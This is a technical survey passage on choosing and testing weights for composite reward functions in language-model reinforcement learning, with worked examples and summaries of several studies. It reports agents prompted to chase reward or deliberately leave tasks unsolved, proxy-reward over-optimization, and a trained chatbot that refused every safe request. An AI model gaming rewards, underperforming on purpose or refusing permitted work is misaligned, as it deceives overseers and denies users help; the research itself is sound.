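Start by varying one weight and holding the others fixed. Each output's reward is then a straight line in that weight, and two straight lines cross at most once. Let $S_i$ be the sum of all the other weighted terms for output $i$. Outputs $i$ and $j$ change places at

$$w_k^* = \frac{S_j - S_i}{r_{k,i} - r_{k,j}}$$

If the two outputs have the same score on term $k$, changing its weight never reverses their ranking. If $w_k^*$ is negative, no positive weight reverses it. Because the formula gives the exact weight at which each pair flips, developers don't have to guess how finely to space the weights they try. A store of 512 prompts with 16 outputs each has 61,440 pairs, and calculating the flips for all of them is still trivial. Sorting the flips by weight shows where the exact weight matters most. For example, if thousands of pairs flip between 0.2 and 0.3 but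 only a few between 0.5 and 2, it matters much more in the first range.

Changing one weight at a time can miss problems that appear only when several weights change together. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) varied all the weights together at random in a system that decides whether a computer program is malicious by adding up weighted claims about it. He drew 200 sets of weights, changing each weight by up to 50% in either direction, and recomputed the decisions from stored claims. After each draw, he also refitted the score threshold for calling a program harmless, using separate development data, because otherwise a general rise in scores would have looked like a change in the quality of the decisions.

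A training reward with a KL penalty needs a similar adjustment. Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged but doubles the strength of the tilt. To compare only the balance between terms, a developer can adjust $\beta$ after each draw of weights to keep the estimated KL divergence constant.

For each weighting, developers can compare the new ranking of outputs with the ranking under the current weights to see how much changes. They usually measure agreement with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To find out whether the change is an improvement, they have to compare the new ranking with a separate measure of quality. They should calculate both correlations within each prompt and then average across prompts.

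The failure rate of the top-ranked output is the fraction of prompts whose highest-scoring output has the fault. A developer would get this rate by sampling as many outputs per prompt as the fixed set contains and keeping the highest-scoring one. It also approximates the tilted policy's failure rate when $\beta$ is close to zero. With a larger $\beta$, lower-ranked outputs keep a substantial probability, so the tilted policy's estimated failure rate is worth reporting too. Variance shares, defined in the previous section, show which term causes most of the reward differences.

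Two weightings often rank the same output first for most prompts, so only the remaining prompts can show a difference between them. Suppose the top output changes from sound to faulty on eight prompts and from faulty to sound on two. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. A stored set of 512 prompts can therefore provide rather little evidence about a rare fault.

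Someone then has to read the outputs that changed places, starting with prompts that have a new top-ranked output. A weighting may reverse 300 pairs, but that count alone doesn't reveal whether the outputs now ranked higher are mostly shorter or more often refusals. Reading may also reveal a fault that has no label yet.

Finally, developers should keep some prompts out of the search for weights. Suppose they test 20 weightings on 256 prompts, and each weighting has a true failure rate of 2%. If the estimates were independent, the lowest of the 20 would average about 0.6% by chance. Real estimates tend to be correlated because they use the same outputs, which makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. To avoid this error, developers can split the stored outputs by prompt before the first sweep, choose weights on one part and report the failure rate on the other. They need to split by prompt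 because outputs to the same prompt resemble each other.

### A worked example with four outputs

Suppose a model has written four outputs to one prompt, and each has a preference score, a rule score and a rubric score.

| Output | Preference | Rule | Rubric | Reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | Has the fault |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 | Good |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | Good |
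| D | −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Sound but unhelpful |

The preference and rubric weights are both 1, and the rule weight is $w$. A scores zero on the rule, so its total is 2.6 for any $w$. The other totals are $1.9 + w$ for B, $1.3 + w$ for C and $-0.3 + w$ for D. A falls below B when $w$ exceeds 0.7, below C when it exceeds 1.3 and below D when it exceeds 2.9. Between 1.3 and 2.9, both good outputs (B and C) score higher than the failure (A), and the unhelpful answer (D) scores lower.

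Suppose the reference model gives the four outputs equal probability and $\beta = 1$. The exponential tilt then gives the failure share and the mean preference score under the optimal policy. The advantage in the table is A's reward after group normalization, with the four outputs as the group.

| Rule weight | Order | Rule's variance share | A's advantage | Failure share | Mean preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
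| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0% | +1.14 | 0.55 | 1.47 |
| 1 | B, A, C, D | −16% | +0.56 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| 2 | B, C, A, D | 20% | −0.34 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 3 | B, C, D, A | 77% | −1.03 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

At a rule weight of 1, the top-ranked output is already sound, but the faulty output A still has a positive advantage, so an update on this group would make A more likely. A developer who checked only the top-ranked output would miss this. The optimal policy would produce A 31% of the time, compared with 25% for the reference model. The rule weight has to exceed about 1.29 to bring that share below 25%, and about 1.63 to make A's advantage negative.

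Mean preference falls from 1.47 to 0.89 as the rule weight rises from 0 to 3, entirely because A is chosen less often. B, C and D all score 1 on the rule, so its weight cannot change their probabilities relative to each other, and their combined mean preference stays at 0.82. Before accepting that a lower failure rate reduces average reward, developers should calculate the average separately for outputs without the fault.

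The covariance formula from the previous section is accurate here only for small changes in weight. At a rule weight of 0, the derivative of the failure share is about −0.248, which predicts a share of 0.30 at weight 1, close to the true 0.31. At weight 3 the prediction is −0.19, which is impossible for a share. In the exact calculation, each extra unit of rule weight divides the odds of A by $e$, so the share stays above 0. Reducing the failure share to 1% would take a rule weight of about 4.8. These figures also depend on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the failure shares at rule weights 0, 1 and 3 are about 0.76, 0.29 and 0.008.

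Raising the rule weight from 0 to 3 also doubles D's share, from 3% to 6%, but a higher rubric weight counteracts this side effect. With a rubric weight of 3 instead of 1, A falls below B at a rule weight of 0.5 and below C at 0.7, while D does not overtake A until 3.7. At a rule weight of 3, the higher rubric weight lowers D's share from 6.3% to 2.1% and A's from 5.7% to 4.2%. Varying only the rule weight would have missed this combination.

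Varying the weights together can break a ranking more often than varying them one at a time. With weights of 1 for preference, 2 for the rule and 1 for the rubric, both good outputs score above A, and A scores above D. Changing only the rubric weight by up to 50% never breaks this order. Changing only the preference weight, or only the rule weight, preserves it across about 80% of the range. When all three vary at once, each uniformly over its range, the order holds in about 63% of draws. In the other draws, A scores above C about as often as D scores above A.

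The scores alone do not show whether D should overtake A, because that depends on the content of the two answers. If A gives a dangerous drug dose and D only recommends asking a pharmacist, D should rank higher. If A's only fault is a missing heading, D should probably rank lower because it is unhelpful.

The same stored scores can also test rewards that are not weighted sums. Suppose the preference score counts only when an output passes the rule, and the rule has no weight of its own. A's total drops from 2.6 to 0.6, which puts it below B and C but above D. For this prompt, this gate has the same effect as a rule weight of 2. The two would differ on other prompts, because the gate removes a failing output's whole preference score, while a rule weight subtracts a fixed amount. Verma recommends gates of this general kind after training a search agent on a weighted sum and finding that its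 grounding and cost scores improved while its exact-match accuracy fell.

### Re-weighting data-science runs

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) re-scores the outputs of agents that write machine-learning code. In its environment, a language model plans an analysis of a data table, inspects the data, fits models and submits one for testing on hidden data. As the agent works, the environment gives it a reward that weights predictive performance at 0.55, code quality at 0.30 and coverage of the plan at 0.15, and then subtracts penalties. A serious violation, such as using the target as an input feature, sets that step's reward to zero under any weighting.

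They recomputed the reward for 3,360 stored runs, 336 for each of ten tasks, under 15 weightings. For each run, they averaged the reward over the steps before the final submission, leaving out anything based on the hidden test. Within each task, they calculated the rank correlation between this average and hidden-test quality. The quality scale puts a trivial baseline at 0 and a reference solution at 1, and runs that never reached a score count as 0.

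| Weights: performance, plan, code | Mean rank correlation | Tasks with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.239 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 (default) | 0.176 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.30, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.134 | 7 of 10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.121 | 8 of 10 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.050 | 6 of 10 |

As expected, the performance term does best, because it measures the same kind of success as the hidden test, on different data. But the correlation stays low under all 15 weightings, from 0.050 to 0.239. Under the default weights, it varies more between tasks, from −0.02 to 0.59, than it does between weightings. Changing the weights helps a little, but none of the 15 weightings makes this reward a good substitute for the hidden test.

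The study also shows why the correlation should be computed within each task. For the final reward under the default weights, the average within-task correlation with hidden-test quality is 0.30. When Tsymbalov and colleagues pool runs from all tasks, the correlation is slightly negative. When they average reward and quality for each way of organizing the agent's work, counting only runs that received a score, the ordinary correlation between the averages is 0.87. A developer who saw only the 0.87 would trust the reward far too much when choosing between two runs on the same task.

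A separate experiment ran agents again under each of the 15 weightings, with 120 runs per weighting. The agents' parameters did not change, but the reward appeared in the feedback they read, so the weights could affect their behaviour. Average quality ranged from 0.496 to 0.550, against 0.521 for the default, and none of the overall differences from the default was distinguishable from zero. The order of the weightings had almost no relation to their order in the re-scoring (rank correlation of about 0.1). This is weak evidence against re-scoring, because the confidence intervals are about ±0.05, so only a large effect would be detectable. The experiment also tested the effect of feedback in a prompt, not of training.

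#### Prompts that ask for reward

Tsymbalov and colleagues also told agents to maximize the reward, showing them either no scoring criteria or the criteria's public names. They paired 480 runs of each version with ordinary runs on the same tasks. The final reward rose by only 0.003 without the names and 0.014 with them, while hidden-test quality fell by 0.050 and 0.039. When they swapped the performance and code weights, the reward-seeking runs still had higher average rewards before submission than the ordinary runs, by 0.021 and 0.026.

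A stronger prompt instructed the agent to treat reward as its only goal and deliberately leave the task unsolved. Over 120 runs, this lowered the final reward by 0.027 and quality by 0.083. The reward therefore penalized this cruder strategy but not the milder one.

Prompts of this kind are an easy way to add failures to a store. A model that tries to score well may write outputs that its ordinary samples do not contain, and developers can then look for a weighting that ranks these outputs below honest work. However, the gains here were small, and these agents had at most eight model calls per run, whereas training optimizes the reward over many updates.

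### Checking the sign of the training signal

Another approach is to recompute the advantages under each weighting and count how many keep their sign. An advantage's sign sets the direction of the update, so sign agreement reflects training more closely than rank agreement does. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for agents that search the web and write reports.

Their agents receive a conventional composite reward for the finished report and additional credit for each search or page visit. A grader model judges how much new support each page provides for each rubric criterion. No new support earns 0, some earns 0.2 and strong support earns 0.5. A search result that the agent never opens can earn 0.1 for each criterion that its short text supports. The credit for each step is capped at 1. They normalize this credit within a group of runs and add it to the ordinary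 advantage from the finished report.

They re-scored 4,152 stored runs, in 519 groups of eight, with 32,966 steps before the final reports. They held the runs and the grader's judgements fixed and recomputed the advantages under 53 configurations of the credit values and the cap. In each of the seven alternatives they report, at least 96.6% of steps kept the sign of their combined advantage. Doubling the credit for strong support preserved 98.4% of signs, and tripling the credit for unopened search results preserved 97.7%.

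Zhu and colleagues state that they selected the reported settings for stability, which makes these figures less reassuring. They do not give the lowest agreement among the 53, so the results show only that some substantial changes make little difference. The experiment also does not vary the weights on the finished report, which are 0.70 for the rubric, 0.15 for citations and 0.05 each for format, number of searches and length. Re-scoring under other values of these weights would address the choice of outcome weights more directly.

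Some of the agreement is guaranteed, because a step with no support earns zero credit under every configuration and credits are never negative. Whenever another step in the group earns credit, the zero-credit step is below the mean and has a negative process advantage. Measuring agreement only among steps that earned some credit would be a stricter test.

Overall sign agreement can also be high when the signs of the most important outputs change. In the four-output example, raising the rule weight from 1 to 2 changes only the failure's sign and preserves the other three. If 1% of stored outputs had a fault and all of their signs changed but no others did, sign agreement would still be 99%. Developers should therefore report sign agreement separately for the outputs with the fault.

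Anyone planning to re-score outputs should record every term, even where it has no effect under the current weights. When a search had already reached the cap through the pages it led to, the system in this study did not query the grader about the search's unopened results, because their credit could not have changed the total. That credit could have changed the total under some other settings, so Zhu and colleagues can give only upper or lower bounds for those settings.

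They trained no model under the alternative values in this analysis. The nearest comparison in their training experiments is a version with no credit for unopened search results, which averaged 60.4 over four benchmarks, against 61.7 with the credit. A small effect on the signs may therefore accompany a modest effect on the trained model, although a gap of that size could also be partly due to chance.

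### Outputs that only training would produce

Re-scoring stored outputs under many weightings measures how sensitive the reward is to the weights. It can also reveal that a weighting ranks a faulty output above sound ones, a problem developers can examine before training. Low scores for every stored failure don't show that a weighting is safe, because training may still produce a different failure that scores higher.

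A store of outputs collected early in training would miss behaviour that develops later, such as DeepSeek's lengthening answers. In Zhu and colleagues' 200-step runs, the average number of interaction turns fell from 13.2 in the first 40 steps to 7.8 in the last 40, while the finished reports grew longer. Different weights might also have led to different new outputs, so a single store cannot show how the policy would change under each weighting.

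How serious this is depends on how much training creates new behaviours rather than selecting among existing ones. Verma found that training mostly made behaviours the model already had more frequent. If that held generally, a large set of stored outputs would contain most of the behaviours that matter, though perhaps in only a few outputs. He limits the claim to the methods he tried, and did not test training that ran much longer, with more varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model.

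Developers can narrow the gap by adding outputs from earlier training runs, especially runs that went wrong, and from prompts that ask for reward. They can also stop a run after a few steps, collect fresh outputs from the new policy and score those under the same weightings. If a weighting that looked safe on the first set of outputs now ranks a new kind of failure highly, they find out before completing the run. They can also compare the failure rate predicted from the first set with the rate in the fresh outputs. The next section covers that comparison and methods that fit the weights to ranked outputs.

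## Fitting weights to ranked outputs, and whether the fit predicts training

Developers can also decide how a set of outputs should rank, then fit weights that produce that ranking. A team at OpenAI did this in 2024 and trained models on the fitted reward, so their study gives some evidence on whether a good ranking before training leads to good behaviour after it.

### Yes-or-no questions added to a helpfulness score

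In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot that declines unsafe requests politely and still answers safe ones. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which contained unsafe requests. When a request called for a refusal, this model's scores did not distinguish between polite refusals, judgmental refusals and answers with the forbidden content.

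The policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each request one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone expresses a wish to harm themselves, adds sympathy and encourages the person to seek help. The third type, compliance, applies to harmless requests, including ones that only look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

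They broke this policy into 21 propositions, each a narrow statement about an output, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A grader model answers yes or no to each one, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_k$. Combinations of propositions define five classes, from ideal down to disallowed content, and the class probabilities serve as further features. That makes 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that deserve an answer. The composite reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the helpfulness score:

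$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The helpfulness score has no weight of its own, so it sets the unit for all the others.

Mu and colleagues' ranked data consisted of about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic outputs each. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the four might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer with the forbidden content. The team instructed a helpful-only model to write each kind, checked the result with the grader and other filters, and sampled again if it lacked the intended traits. The policy then determines the ranking, so nobody has to compare outputs by hand. People labelled only 518 outputs, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

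### The hinge loss

Let $y_a$ be an output that should rank above $y_b$. The fit minimizes the average of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

over all such pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better output leads by at least 1. If the lead is smaller, or negative, the loss is the amount still missing. Each pair that falls short pushes the weights in the direction $\phi(y_a) - \phi(y_b)$, which raises the weights on features that the better output has and the worse one lacks. The loss is convex in the weights, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

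The four outputs in the previous section's example show how this differs from checking the order alone. Suppose A's only fault is a missing heading, so that B and C should beat A, and A should beat the unhelpful D. The preference weight stays at 1. With a rule weight of 2 and a rubric weight of 1, the totals are 3.9 for B, 3.3 for C, 2.6 for A and 1.7 for D. The order is right, but C leads A by only 0.7 and A leads D by only 0.9, so the average loss over the five pairs is 0.08. A higher rule weight would widen C's lead over A but narrow A's lead over D, and with the rubric weight fixed at 1, no rule weight gives both pairs a lead of at least 1. Raising the rubric weight to 2 and the rule weight to 2.1 gives both pairs that lead and reduces the loss to zero.

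Many other sets of weights would also bring it to zero. Mu and colleagues chose among them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and used the strongest penalty that did not raise the error on held-out prompts. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The required lead of 1 is in units of the helpfulness score, so a new helpfulness model needs a new fit. The lead's effect on the policy also depends on the KL penalty. Under the optimal policy, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output over the other by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A perfect fit therefore determines the order of the outputs but is little help in predicting how often the trained model will produce the second-best one.

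### The error rate before training

Before any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues measured how often the fitted reward scored a worse output above the ideal one on held-out prompts. They counted only pairs that include the ideal output, so this error rate misses cases where the reward scored forbidden content above a clumsy refusal. The error rate depended heavily on the size of the grader.

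| Grader | Error, hard refusal | Error, soft refusal | Error, comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Largest | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader answered only 44% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on the human-labelled outputs, yet the reward built on it ranked hard refusals fairly well. This is possible because a fit can use consistent mistakes. On several propositions the grader was right less than 10% of the time, and a feature that is nearly always wrong becomes informative when its weight changes sign. Such a fit depends on the mistakes staying the same, and they may change once training changes the outputs.

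The fit needed only about 300 prompts per category to reach a low error rate, far fewer than the full set contained. This figure is based on ranking error alone, not on training models with rewards fitted to smaller sets. The held-out outputs came from the same synthetic recipe as the fitted ones, and the grader had helped filter them. A low error rate shows that the reward detects the faults its designers anticipated.

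### Training on the fitted reward

The team then trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is older than GRPO and estimates the baseline with a separate network instead of a group of outputs. They compared three large models: one used helpfulness data alone, another added safety comparisons labelled by people, and the third added the fitted rules. Human evaluators, who could not see which model had written an answer, judged how often each model avoided unsafe content and how often it avoided refusing safe requests. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates.

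| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data alone | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The fitted rules gave the best balance as measured by F1, though the margin over helpfulness data alone is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The models differed more in safety than in F1. The evaluation set had 283 safe prompts and only 70 that called for a hard refusal, and the reported standard errors suggest that the safety rate averages over all of them. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, automated grading found no unsafe content in 69% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 96% with fitted rules and 99.8% with human safety data. A developer who cared mainly about avoiding unsafe answers would have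 chosen the human data, even though the fitted rules had the higher F1.

Part of the gain came from an earlier step, in which the model with fitted rules learned to imitate the ideal synthetic outputs. In medium-sized models, this imitation step without the rule-based reward raised the safe share from 84.9% to 89.2%, and adding the reward raised it to 94.5%. The reward had a much larger effect on refusal style. The imitation step alone produced no ideally worded hard refusals after training, compared with 76.7% when the reward was added.

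#### Hand-set weights against fitted ones

The same study tried weights set by hand. The base vector gives the five classes four evenly spaced values: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable with imperfect style, −1/3 for both unacceptable and illogical outputs, and −1 for disallowed content. One model was trained with these weights and another with the same weights multiplied by ten.

| Weights (medium-sized models) | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
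|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Hand-set, base vector | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set, ten times base | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

The first two column headings in the appendix table are swapped for these rows. The correct order is clear from the main text, which reports that hand-set weights caused more over-refusals and that the tenfold version was about as safe as the model trained on human safety data. In the same table, the PPO rows for a reward model trained on outdated safety data fit the headings as printed.

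The F1 scores are too close to establish that fitting is better overall. The fitted weights led to fewer refusals of safe requests, while the hand-set weights multiplied by ten led to less unsafe content. The style column shows the effect of scale most clearly. With the base weights, an ideal refusal earns only 0.67 more than a clumsy one, and differences in the helpfulness score can easily outweigh that. Multiplying the weights by ten widens the gap to 6.7.

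The rise in over-refusals is harder to explain. A larger weight also rewards good answers to safe requests more strongly, so over-refusals should have fallen if training on one prompt did not affect the others. One possible reason, based on the feature list, is that the proposition that the output states an inability to comply belongs to none of the five classes on safe requests. The fitted reward can penalize it as a separate feature, but hand-set class weights cannot do so directly. Shared parameters may also contribute, since a stronger reward for refusing unsafe requests can make the model refuse safe ones too. Mu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

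#### Where the error rate misled

Soft refusals had an error rate of only 0.5% with the largest grader, yet the first trained models wrote them in poor style. The team had used about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as safe requests. Using about equal numbers fixed the style without harming the other safety measures. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to safe requests also shifted the trained model's balance between safety and over-refusal. An error rate calculated separately for each response type doesn't depend on how often each type occurs, so it could not have predicted either result.

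Changing the grader's size produced another mismatch between error rates and training results. As the grader grew, the trained models over-refused less, as the error rates for safe requests would suggest. But the style of their hard refusals got worse before it improved, even though the error rate for hard refusals fell with each increase in grader size. Mu and colleagues think that the smallest grader's reward mostly encouraged refusing, so the model refused often and in good style, and that with middle-sized graders the model learned to refuse less but did not learn good style.

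### A reward model that did not penalize refusals

The human-data model in these comparisons came from a second attempt. After the first PPO run on human safety data, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation set, which gave it a perfect safety score.

The cause was in the comparisons used to train its reward model. The instructions had asked annotators for varied outputs but had not specified how many safe requests should include a refusal among the bad answers. Only a third of them did, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The safety data caused the fault even though it made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. For every safe request, the team replaced one non-ideal answer with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the reward model and the policy.

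After the PPO run, a plot of average rewards on a set of safe requests showed that the faulty reward model scored good answers and refusals almost the same. A few minutes of scoring stored outputs before the run would have revealed this.

A check of the order alone might have missed that refusals and good answers earned about the same reward on safe requests, because a good answer that scores only slightly higher still counts as correctly ranked. Without a clear difference in reward on safe requests, training did nothing there to counter the habit of refusing, which the reward strongly encouraged on unsafe ones. Developers can guard against this by listing the outputs that training must not favour, such as a bare refusal, an empty answer or a long apology, and adding one of each to the stored outputs for every kind of prompt. They can then compare average scores as well as ranks. The check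 is worth repeating after the reward model is corrected, since the corrected model here still led to a policy that refused about 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation.

### Later work on fitted weights

The hinge loss is one of several ways to fit weights to rankings. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2024) used logistic regression, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula to a weighted sum of scores. They had a language model score each output on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and repetition, and added length as a fourteenth. They standardized every feature before fitting, so the sizes of the coefficients can be compared directly.

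Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted weights to complete rankings. They turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, a long statement of intended behaviour, into 329 scored criteria, and kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters each scored and ranked candidate outputs. The fit used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the probability of choosing output $i$ from those that remain is

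$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_{j\,\text{remaining}} e^{R_j}}$$

With two outputs, this loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike the hinge loss, it never reaches zero. If some weighting ranks every output correctly, scaling up those weights always improves the fit, so regularization or early stopping is needed to limit their size.

A fit also copies the faults of the rankings. For Gemma, one of the three models, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the ranking model had the full text of the constitution, which discourages sycophancy. Because each criterion had its own weight, the error was easy to see and correct. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that restricted weights to zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, with similar results.

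They then tested whether changing a weight changes a trained model. For 1,000 prompts per topic, they selected the highest-scoring output under each weighting from a fixed pool of candidates, and fine-tuned the model to imitate the selected outputs. Everything else stayed the same. A higher weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful on harmful requests and also more harmful. A penalty on sycophancy reduced how far a model's rating of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. Both effects also appeared on kinds of prompt left out of training. Side effects included a shift towards more liberal answers in some models when the helpfulness weight was raised, most clearly for Gemma under a strong conservative weighting.

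This is good evidence that re-scoring predicts the direction of change when the model learns from the re-scored outputs. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which can produce outputs that are not in the pool. The paper notes this limit. Each setting also had only one training run.

### Best-of-n selection as a check

A cheap step towards training is to apply selection pressure without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, developers draw $n$ outputs from the policy, keep the one with the highest reward, and then judge the kept outputs by some other measure, such as a failure label. A larger $n$ applies more pressure. If ties and repeated outputs are rare, the KL divergence of the kept outputs from the policy is close to

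$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0.6 for $n=4$, 1.8 for $n=16$ and 4.5 for $n=256$. Developers can use these values to choose an $n$ that matches the divergence they expect from a training run.

A store with $N$ outputs per prompt already contains the answer for every $n$ up to $N$. Number the outputs from the lowest reward to the highest. The output in place $k$ is the best of $n$ outputs drawn at random from the store with probability

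$$\binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The failure rate at each $n$ is the sum of this probability over the faulty outputs. In the earlier four-output example with a rule weight of 1, the order is B, A, C, D, and A has the fault. The failure rate is 25% at $n=1$, 33% at $n=2$, 25% at $n=3$ and zero at $n=4$, so mild selection makes the fault more common before strong selection removes it. A developer who looked only at the top output of all four would miss this rise, even though a short or heavily penalized training run might end up there.

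#### Over-optimization

When the output with the highest reward among $n$ samples is kept, its average reward never falls as $n$ grows, because a larger sample has a higher maximum on average. Its true quality can stop rising or fall, because selection favours outputs whose reward is too high by mistake as well as good outputs. If true quality and the reward's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, exactly half of the gain in reward is a gain in true quality at every $n$. With heavy-tailed errors, that share can be much smaller when $n$ is large.

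Testing whether the fit predicts training requires a measure of true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) introduced an experimental design that became common. One reward model, the gold model, stands in for human judgement and labels the comparisons. A second, the proxy, learns from those labels. Researchers then use the proxy to select outputs and score them with both models. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the apparent gain is false.

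Go and colleagues followed this design with up to 256 outputs for each of 100 prompts. The gap widened with $n$ for every proxy, but the gold score began to lag at a larger $n$ for the weighted sum of features than for a standard reward model. They also fitted two copies of each kind of reward to separate halves of the data. Under selection, the two weighted sums diverged less than the two standard models did, presumably because a reward with only 14 coefficients can fit little noise.

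In a further test at $n=16$, a separate language model compared the selected outputs with ordinary ones. On one dataset, outputs selected by the weighted sum won 74% of comparisons, against 59% for those selected by a standard reward model of the same size. On the other dataset the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the error. These results support using fitted weights to select outputs, but the test did not measure how well such a reward works over thousands of training updates.

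### Reward accuracy and results after training

The largest comparison of all three stages, from stored outputs to selection to training, evaluates whole reward models, not the weights of a composite reward. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model must score the one good output above three bad ones. They then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. A model's score on the stored outputs correlated at 0.87 with its average result after selection.

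PPO runs with 17 reward models all started from the same policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring the stored outputs with a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes.

| Reward models | Number | Score on stored outputs | Result of best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
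| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different lineage or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Scores on the stored outputs identified the bad reward models, which had learned from comparisons with the winner and loser swapped, but did not help predict training results among the better ones. Among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point gap on stored outputs corresponded to almost no difference after training, when the lowest-scoring model reached 60.2 and the highest-scoring reached 59.8. Each figure is from the best checkpoint across several settings, which may have narrowed the differences somewhat.

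The five mismatched models show a more serious failure. Three started from a different branch of the policy's model family, and two were trained on a different set of prompts. Of all 17 reward models, the one with the highest score on stored outputs also had the best result in best-of-n selection, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Without the three deliberately bad models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.7 between the score on stored outputs and the result after PPO. A developer using best-of-n selection would not have seen the problem, even though the outputs came from the same policy that PPO then trained.

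Other comparisons gave similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of its time, a higher score on the first version of RewardBench was associated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 for three tests of how well a reward model fits individual users. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, in which case even 0.37 could easily be chance.

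#### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a training update also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to arbitrarily slow learning if its scores for the policy's outputs barely vary. The reason is visible in the gradient of the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}[(R-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, where $\bar R$ is the mean reward on the prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most

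$$\sigma_R \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}$$

so it shrinks to zero along with the standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the reward. The paper also points out that one reward model can give widely spread scores to the outputs of one language model and nearly equal scores to those of another. That might be why mismatched reward models did badly in the PPO runs, although Malik and colleagues do not show it.

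Developers can check the spread before training using only the stored scores of the current policy's outputs. The margin in the hinge loss also helps, because it requires a gap between scores as well as the right order. Group normalization restores the size of the update but amplifies any noise in the grades by the same factor.

#### Replaying stored outputs

Replaying training on stored outputs with new reward weights is unlikely to be a reliable test of those weights, because replay can fail even when the reward is unchanged. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every output from a run on mathematics problems and repeated the original updates in the same order from the same starting model. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. A standard correction for the mismatch between the replayed model and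 the one that wrote the outputs delayed the drop until about step 600. The paper attributes the collapse to subtracting the baseline, which pushes the two models further apart once they differ slightly.

The starting model came within one percentage point of the fully trained model on three benchmarks when it was trained, without rewards, to imitate the outputs from the last of the run's 1,000 steps. These late outputs therefore contained most of what the model gained from the run, and a set of outputs collected before training would not include them.

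#### What carries over to the choice of weights

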